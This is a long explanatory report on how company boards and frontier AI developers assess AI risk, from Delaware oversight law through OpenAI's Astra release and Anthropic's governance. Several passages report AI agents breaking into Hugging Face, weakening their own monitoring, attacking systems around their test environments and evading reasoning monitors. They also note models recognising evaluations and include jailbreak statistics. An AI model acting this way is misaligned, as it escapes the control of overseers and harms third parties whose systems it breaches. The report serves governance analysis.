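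Defenders of the "normal" view can rightly reply that security engineers have always coped with human hackers searching for flaws, and that Hugging Face did stop the attack. But the breach weakens one of their main arguments, because it happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the main model responsible or given it any important job. Companies may also be less cautious than these defenders assume. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Jackson cites, almost a quarter of firms already using AI said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

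The number of published incidents won't settle the dispute, because it rises both when agents behave worse and when companies look harder. A better test would run each new generation of models through the same tasks, with the best safeguards available at the time, and have outsiders search the full records for anything the monitors missed. In a hypothetical example, one model breaks its limits in 20 of 1,000 runs and the monitors catch 19. Its more capable successor breaks them in only 5 of 1,000 runs, but the monitors catch one, so undetected violations rise from one to four even though total violations fall by three quarters.

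If undetected violations keep falling as models improve, AI is behaving like earlier technologies that engineers gradually made safe. If violations rise even after developers have fixed every known weakness, agents are learning to evade oversight faster than people can improve it, and the comparison with electricity fails. The investigators would have to check ordinary work as well as tests, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them.

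The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI found or published most of its 2026 cases months late, and agents were still weakening its monitoring in October, after it had investigated the July breach. But it caught the October cases within weeks. Both sides want companies to isolate their agents, limit what the agents can access and prepare to recover from failures. They disagree most about whether developers should keep building more capable agents in the meantime. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

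## What company directors are taught about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Most directors oversee companies that buy AI systems instead of building them. Since 2023, lawyers, directors' associations and universities have offered these directors more and more guidance on AI. Much of it begins by explaining the law, including when a court would hold directors personally responsible for failing to prevent a disaster.

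### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges largely decide what American directors owe their companies. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $260 million in fines and settlements. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff responsible.

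The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. Directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, not for a decision made in good faith, however foolish it looks afterwards. The judge reasoned that directors who feared personal liability for bad decisions would turn down risky projects that investors wanted.

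*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) explains that in 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it.

The court applied this to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak in 2015 had killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The court let the shareholders' case go ahead because the board had allegedly set up no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that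 following food regulations did not count as such a system. Directors have wide freedom to design one, but the court said they must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" (quoted in Skadden, 2019).

Boeing's board faced a similar claim from shareholders after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board. The judge let the claim proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). At that stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' account is true. They alleged that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

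In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of another Boeing aircraft at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed their claims (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). By then Boeing had a board committee for aerospace safety, which received many reports. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* quotes Zurn as writing that Delaware does not hold directors liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

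Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarizes what a Caremark claim requires when the board has a reporting system. A warning must clearly signal illegality or imminent damage to the company and closely relate to the harm that follows, and the directors must consciously ignore it. Debevoise advises boards to assign responsibility for their most important risks and keep a record of their discussions.

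A board can follow this sensible advice and still miss the danger. BP's directors received reassuring injury figures before the Texas City explosion, and a court might well have accepted those reports as a working system. The duty makes directors ask for information about serious risks, but it does little to ensure that they get the right information or respond well to it.

Very few of these cases reach trial. A trial over an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers began in July 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Blue Bell case was the first to complete a trial, in March 2026, after more than a decade of litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would probably win, although their testimony about how problems reached the board had surprised the court.

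### Why lawyers ask whether AI is "mission-critical"

Judges look hardest at what lawyers call "mission-critical" risks, which threaten something the whole business depends on. Blue Bell could not survive long if its ice cream made people ill, and Boeing could not sell aircraft that airlines thought unsafe. Lawyers therefore ask whether a particular company has come to depend on AI as heavily. A lender whose AI system approves every loan probably has, but a brewery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has not.

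Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in May 2026, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim about the oversight of AI. The nearest precedent is a 2021 case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott. The judge dismissed the claim, but wrote that as cyber risks become clear, "corporate governance must evolve to address them". Bafus and colleagues think AI is a natural next step for the oversight doctrine, especially where it is central to a company's business.

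Directors also have few rules to measure themselves against. In other areas, such as financial reporting, the law sets minimum steps that give a board some assurance. An article published by Mondaq in March 2026 argues that AI regulation is too fragmented to provide a similar minimum, so directors who comply with it still can't be fully confident that they have done enough.

This uncertainty helps explain the demand for guidance. It also benefits the law firms that write much of that guidance, since worried boards buy legal advice. After the second Boeing ruling, a director who gives AI any attention has little reason to fear personal liability. Fear of being sued may prompt boards to discuss AI, but it is a poor way to judge how much attention the subject deserves.

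### Harm to people outside the company

The duty of oversight protects outsiders only indirectly. Directors owe it to the company, and shareholders who enforce it sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Zurn acknowledged this in 2021, writing that the "primary victims" of the crashes were the dead and their families, but that corporate law also recognises Boeing and its stockholders as victims. The $237.5 million settled a claim for Boeing's losses, and families had to seek compensation separately.

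The duty of oversight therefore does little to correct a company's weak incentive to prevent harm larger than its own value. In the earlier example of the $200 million safeguard, the directors could read every report, debate the safeguard for a day and reject it because it would cost the company more than it saved. They would almost certainly have met their duty. Even if a court held them personally liable for a disaster, their wealth would cover only a tiny part of the harm.

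The judge's defence of lenient rules in the Caremark case also applies poorly to catastrophes. Investors can accept a risky project because they own shares in many companies and the successes pay for the failures, but nobody can spread their investments widely enough to escape a global catastrophe.

Legislators can close part of this gap. Larkin and colleagues note that directors have discretion over business risks but can't choose to disobey clear legal obligations. If a law required the $200 million safeguard, a board that knowingly left it out would be breaking the law, and shareholders would have a much stronger case. The duty of oversight can therefore help enforce rules that protect the public, but only once those rules exist.

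### What the guides for directors cover

Several organisations have turned these legal worries into practical guidance. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the main American directors' association, published a guide by Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), *Implementing AI Governance*. Its Australian counterpart, the Australian Institute of Company Directors, published an article by one of its members, Nelson (2026), *Five AI risk signals boards can’t afford to miss*. EqualAI, an American nonprofit, has a governance playbook for boards. Its president, Miriam Vogel, discussed the playbook on a podcast by the law firm WilmerHale in July 2026.

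| Guidance | Main risks | Typical advice |
|---|---|---|
| NACD's guide | Unreliable or opaque products from suppliers, biased training data, copyright, staff using unapproved tools, loss of entry-level jobs | Ask managers for a map of the AI tools in use and the data each can reach |
| Nelson's article | Faked voices and messages, faster cyberattacks, fragile productivity gains, dependence on a few models, too much trust in AI | Stop relying on a familiar voice to approve a payment |
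| EqualAI's playbook, as Vogel describes its purpose | Legal exposure, damage to the brand, directors' duties | Find out where the whole company uses AI |
| Bafus and colleagues' article | Breaking the law, privacy, cyberattacks, intellectual property, effects on staff | Make one manager responsible for each AI system |

NACD's guide and the two articles do not discuss catastrophic or existential risk. The NACD guide covers risk as one of four subjects, alongside strategy, capital allocation and competence, and encourages directors to see AI as a way to create business value. Its list of warning signs includes managers who are reluctant to end failing pilot projects. It also describes a company that put its directors through a simulated crisis over an AI discrimination lawsuit, a serious problem for a company but a much smaller one than a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The exercise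 exposed gaps in the company's procedures.

Nelson's omissions are more striking because the article summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which discusses biological weapons and loss of control at length. Nelson repeats the report's evidence that AI can find flaws in software, and suggests that boards check how quickly their companies fix them, but does not mention that the report's experts disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. A director who read only the article would reasonably conclude that the report was about fraud, hacking and productivity.

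This selection is defensible because Nelson chose the signals most relevant to boards today. The directors of a supermarket chain can't do much about how a developer trains its models, but they can guard against a fake phone call that persuades an accountant to send money abroad. Many readers would probably give up on a short guide that devoted half its length to extinction.

Some of the ordinary advice would also help with larger dangers. Nelson recommends clear limits on what AI systems may do by themselves. Nelson also recommends quarterly reports on incidents and near misses, much as nuclear operators track events that could lead to worse ones. Dependence on a few models is a concern far beyond one company, but Nelson asks each board only for its own contingency plan. If every company plans to switch to the same alternative supplier, that supplier may be unable to serve them all.

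The main problem with leaving out catastrophic risk is that directors may never learn that some of their decisions affect it. A company that makes laboratory equipment, runs a power grid or invests in AI developers has more influence over that risk than a supermarket does, but its directors read the same guides.

### Six weeks at Cambridge

A few university courses take a wider view. The University of Cambridge offers "Strategic Risk Management in the Age of AI", a six-week online course that costs $3,150 and takes six to eight hours a week. Its leaders are Alexandru Marcoci, who works at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Magda Osman, a research professor at the university's business school who studies how people make decisions. The course draws on existential risk studies, behavioural economics and organisational science, and treats AI as both a danger in itself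 and something that makes other dangers worse.

The course has one module a week. The last column of the table applies each module to a fictional electricity company whose board must decide whether AI agents may reroute power after a fault.

| Week | Module | What a learner from the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundations of strategic risk assessment | Decide whether to count harm to hospitals that lose power, or only the company's losses |
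| 2 | Horizon scanning, risk drivers and interconnected risks | Discover that neighbouring companies plan to use agents built on the same model |
| 3 | Causal analysis for strategic risk assessment | Trace how one bad update could black out several regions |
| 4 | Expert judgement | Get separate estimates from engineers and security specialists before they discuss them |
| 5 | Scenario planning and strategic foresight | Test the plan against a future in which the last staff who can run the grid by hand have retired |
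| 6 | Effective communication of risk | Show the board the range of estimates and which decisions depend on them |

The order makes sense because each step builds on the one before. Specialists can't estimate the chance of a regional blackout until somebody has described how one could happen, and a scenario about retired operators matters more once the board knows that the agents share a weakness. Learners finish with a complete risk assessment and a plan for communicating it, which they test in a project based on realistic scenarios.

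Weeks four and five cover the expert elicitation and scenario planning techniques described earlier, so the evidence for them applies here too. No published trial seems to have tested whether the course improves participants' decisions.

Cambridge intends the course for anyone responsible for understanding or managing strategic risks, including people in banks, manufacturers, hospitals, insurers, government departments and international organisations. Learners should have a degree but need no technical background. The course is meant for senior decision-makers as well as risk specialists, but it takes 36 to 48 hours, which is a lot to ask of a director whose board meets only a few times a year. Risk officers may be more likely to enrol than directors, which could still help if the board wants to hear what they have learned.

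Harvard's executive programme, *Leadership in Emerging Technology*, is broader but pays less attention to extreme risks. It covers generative AI, autonomous systems, digital currencies, synthetic biology and space. Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff to the US Secretary of Defense, leads the course, which is for policymakers, technologists and senior leaders in business and government. Participants assess operational, geopolitical and legal risks and practise responding to a cyber incident. Teaching AI and synthetic biology together is useful because the danger of an engineered pandemic depends on both. But the course description emphasises security and strategy and does not mention existential risk, so participants might learn much more about competition with rival countries than about disasters that would harm every country.

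### What the surveys of boards measure

Among the S&P 500, a group of large American companies, the share disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). This is the most quoted figure about boards and AI. It comes from The Conference Board, a business research organisation that reads the annual reports companies file with the US government.

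The Conference Board's earlier *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025) put the share for the same year at 72% rather than 83%, based on filings available by 15 August. Late filings alone can hardly explain the difference, because about 39% of companies would have had to file after that date, and all of them would have had to disclose an AI risk. Most large companies file in the first few months of the year, so the way of counting probably changed as well. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) adds that the earlier count defined AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation.

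Either way, the increase is large, but a company can disclose a risk in one sentence written by its lawyers. Disclosure also protects the company if shareholders later complain that they weren't warned. The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives suggests which risks companies have in mind. When asked which AI risks were most significant to their companies, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% operational problems and 27% lawsuits.

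Other surveys measure what boards do and know.

| Question | Result | Who answered, or what was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the full board set aside time for AI? | More than 62% do | Directors of American public companies, 2025 |
| Does AI come up at every meeting? | 26% say yes | 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, late 2025 |
| Has the board checked where the company uses AI? | 21% have | 211 respondents from public company boards, 2025 |
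| Has the board written AI into its committees' duties? | Slightly under 25% have | The same 211 |
| Is the board highly fluent in AI? | 23% say yes | 130 executives, mostly at American public companies |
| Does the board have little or no knowledge of AI? | 66% say yes | Directors surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey |

The figure on time comes from NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), as do the figures on checks and committees in Sandlin and colleagues' guide. The share of directors who discuss AI at every meeting comes from Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, and the figure on fluency comes from The Conference Board. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) and Vogel, in the podcast, both report the same McKinsey survey result.

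Boards now talk about AI, but only about a fifth have checked where their companies use it, which is the first thing almost every guide recommends. A board can't judge the danger from a faulty model if it doesn't know which of the company's systems use that model.

Directors with relevant expertise are rare. The Conference Board found that disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% to 2.7% between 2021 and 2025, though its press release calls this a share of directors in one place and a share of companies in another. Axios cites a different report in which 13% of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI-related expertise. The figure evidently depends on what counts as expertise, and a director might know how to sell AI software without knowing how it fails. The rise the Conference Board found is an 80% increase, but it still leaves nearly all boardrooms without a specialist.

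Two 2026 reports give conflicting figures for AI oversight by the boards of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. In February, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reported that nearly half of these boards had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. In April, Axios, citing McKinsey, reported that only 39% had any form of AI oversight. Assigning the task to a committee is a form of oversight, so the 39% figure is probably older or uses a narrower definition.

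Unfortunately, the published highlights of these surveys do not show how many companies rehearse an AI incident. A rehearsal would test whether the new committees work, and at least one company has tried it, as in NACD's example of the simulated lawsuit. Only 26% of the executives in The Conference Board's survey said their companies would focus on improving the board's AI education or skills, and 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

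### What an ordinary company can do

Directors who do learn about existential risk may reasonably ask what their company is supposed to do about it. A furniture maker does not train AI models, and developers would lose little revenue if it stopped buying them. Its directors also owe their duties to the company. On this view, teaching them about extinction wastes time they could spend on problems they can solve.

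In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. They describe three roles for other organisations: controlling risks where they build or use AI, rewarding safer developers, and helping society cope with disruption. For the study, they reviewed the literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises that RAND had designed.

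A small company should at least put a named executive in charge of AI, list where it uses AI, sort those uses by risk, and make sure people can override AI in important decisions. These basic steps mostly protect the company and its customers. They would reduce catastrophic risk only where an AI failure could spread, for instance through a power grid.

Purchasing could have more effect, but only if buyers act together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $12.5 million a year from each large customer, and a safeguard against misuse would cost it $200 million a year. If one customer threatens to leave, the developer would lose less money by letting it go than by adopting the safeguard. If sixteen do, the two losses are equal, and if more do, adopting the safeguard costs less. But each customer would rather let the others make the threat, since the safeguard would protect everyone. That is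 a good reason for the common purchasing standards that Cibralic and colleagues want industry groups to promote.

A customer's threat to leave also has to be credible. A developer with more demand than it can serve can replace the customers it loses. Procurement helps with catastrophic risk only if the contract covers that risk, and buyers tend to ask for what they need themselves, such as protection for their own data, which does not stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus.

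Insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack basic safeguards, much as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer favoured well-run plants. But an insurance policy has a maximum payout. If that maximum is $500 million and the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, the insurer's expected cost is $500,000 a year, whether the disaster does $1 billion of harm or $1 trillion. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about the largest dangers from its premium.

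Large investors have a better reason to care, because a global catastrophe would damage nearly everything they own. They can ask about safety before they buy shares in a developer and vote on its policies afterwards. Vogel said that shareholder proposals about AI at S&P 500 companies had more than quadrupled in a year, but it is unclear how many of them concerned catastrophic risk. An investor that gains from an AI boom also may not want to slow it down.

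The Institute for Sustainable Development agrees with RAND that business should act before governments do, but thinks RAND expects too much of the companies that use AI. *Beyond Regulation* (2026) compares RAND's approach to giving car buyers "a blueprint to build their own seatbelts", and argues that the makers of the most capable models should build in the safeguards and be liable for failures. That criticism is largely right about loss of control and biological misuse, since a customer can't inspect or retrain the model it rents. It is a little unfair to Cibralic and colleagues, who also ask developers and cloud companies for separate AI risk teams and documented arguments that their systems are safe. Companies that use AI also still need their own safeguards, because a developer can't know which of a hospital's decisions need a human override.

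RAND provides more evidence that these measures are feasible than that they work. Romanosky and colleagues, who studied catastrophic harms specifically, also suggest focusing on promising measures that don't need federal action. They mention well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers as improvements that could come soon. A company could support both through its trade association at little cost.

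Preparation is the most dependable contribution many ordinary companies can make, because they can do it without agreement from competitors and without knowing how a disaster will begin. A supermarket chain has almost no influence over whether an AI-assisted attack shuts down payments and communications across a country. But it can keep selling food during the outage if it has practised running its warehouses without those systems and accepting handwritten credit notes.

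## What the leaders of AI companies must assess, 2023 to 2026

Customers can't inspect or retrain the models they rent, so the most important safety decisions fall to the few companies that train them. The leaders of a frontier AI developer must judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or could break into other companies' computers by itself. They must also judge whether they can safely finish and sell it. Since 2023 their main tool has been the frontier safety framework, a set of rules that each company writes for itself.

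### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The central idea of these frameworks is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of ability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model, which makes an existing danger considerably worse. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

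| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert design a dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| Improving AI | Is worth a capable mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes AI progress five times faster for several months |

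OpenAI begins with automated tests. It decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask human experts to investigate if a model reaches them. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker might be able to set up the same thing. It still treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

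The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results and the safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets a threshold for a danger only if the danger is also measurable and its harm is immediate or impossible to prevent once it has begun. These conditions keep the list of dangers short enough to act on, but they exclude slow damage to institutions. OpenAI put a model's ability to resist shutdown or undermine its safeguards in a secondary "research" category, partly because nobody could yet measure it rigorously.

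### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated no earlier model of its own above High. It stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

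OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It had already been tightening security since July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. If monitoring indicated that a model had probably broken out of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

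On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra, and did so on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that such limits also prevent some legitimate work to fix weaknesses.

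One of the results OpenAI published shows how hard it is to judge safeguards. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work would be about 59% (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also needs monitors that detect repeated attempts.

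The second test, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none, which is a large improvement. However, even if a model made no attempt in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3%, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

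The monitors read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI delayed parts of a valuable product and spent heavily on safeguards, so the framework probably had some effect, but it is hard to say how much because the two-week pause was a response to the breach. OpenAI also did less than the framework required. For a Critical model, it had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the update. The 2025 framework contained no Critical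 standard, so a director could not have used one to check the decision.

Later in September, OpenAI held back another model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its first framework. It promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that promise in February 2026.

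Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but does not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

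This argument against pausing has some truth, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Under its own framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, remains safer than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

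In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the AI blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It would have had that freedom without any policy, so the clarification does not replace the promises.

Anthropic added a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then send the report to the board. The board must approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. This exception is sensible because executives under commercial pressure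 will find that argument the most tempting.

### Why developers limit abilities instead of probabilities

A risk threshold, which caps the probability of a given harm, is a more direct way to limit harm than a capability threshold. American nuclear regulators, for example, have long used a goal of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years, and aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours.

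*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they address what people care about. A model's abilities matter only because of the harm they could lead to, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. But risk thresholds are much harder to apply reliably.

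Suppose a board decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It asks its advisers two questions.

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts each year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Extra chance of success per attempt, because of the model | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extra attacks expected each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

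The estimates range from a tenth of the limit to a thousand times the limit, so the board could justify either decision. A capability threshold avoids some of this uncertainty, because testers can give novices a laboratory task and measure whether the model helps them without estimating how many terrorists there are.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

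OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly not put a number on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic asks for a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" and "significantly" mean. Without a number, two executives can approve the same release while one believes the remaining risk is 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million.

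### Methods borrowed from nuclear power and oil

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to make such numbers more reliable by adapting the method that nuclear engineers use with event trees. Assessors go through a checklist of an AI system's abilities and the ways people might use it, trace how each could lead to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record their reasoning for each estimate. This is more systematic than a general discussion, but the estimates are still judgements, because nobody has failure records for AI models like those for pumps and valves.

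The most detailed numbers are for cybercrime. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into steps and asked how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts estimated these effects for AI systems with different test scores, and a computer combined their estimates thousands of times to show the range of possible results.

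Separating the factors is useful because small changes multiply. In a hypothetical example, AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, attacks per attacker by 30%, the success rate by 10% and the damage per success by 20%. None of these increases alone would alarm a board, but together they roughly double the expected damage (1.2 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 2.06).

The method works for cybercrime because there are many past attacks to start from. It can't reliably quantify the risk of losing control of an AI system, because there is no comparable record and the system might take steps that no analyst had listed. Estimates based on test scores stop being informative when a model gets everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A high score can also mislead if the problems were in the model's training data. Because of this concern, OpenAI built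 another version of the test from newer flaws.

Another technique, the "safety case", does not require an overall probability. It is a documented argument that something is safe enough, and companies that run oil platforms in British waters have had to give one to the regulator since a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The strong arguments in Anthropic's policy are similar, except that no regulator has to accept them. They are also getting harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

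### Who can overrule the chief executive

At both companies, the top executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have the most to gain from a release, so it matters whether anyone can overrule them.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares in the company, campaigned for his return. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

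The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. They also had not given the public a detailed explanation, which might have won them support. The dispute was about trust in Altman rather than a particular dangerous model, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a release, though staff and investors would have at least as much money at stake in that case.

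OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and that September gave it the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power is more practical than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because directors can use it without threatening the company's survival. However, OpenAI's four announcements about Astra do not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether any director questioned the decision.

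Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this is not enough, because the law allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company therefore designed a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose most of its directors.

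Anthropic disclosed the limits of this arrangement when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz, also on thezvi, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

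If the trustees believed that a new model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. By then the model might already be on sale. The Trust could also lose the dispute if the staff sided with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

The structure still has advantages over OpenAI's in 2023. Directors who opposed a release would have the support of an independent body, and ordinary investors could not vote them out. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, which would give it better evidence before a dispute. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).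 Narasimhan's industry has long tested dangerous products before selling them, but neither man is known as a specialist in AI safety.

### What the law requires, and what companies have promised

Until 2025 these frameworks were almost entirely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

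SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far lower than those in most other definitions.

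| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
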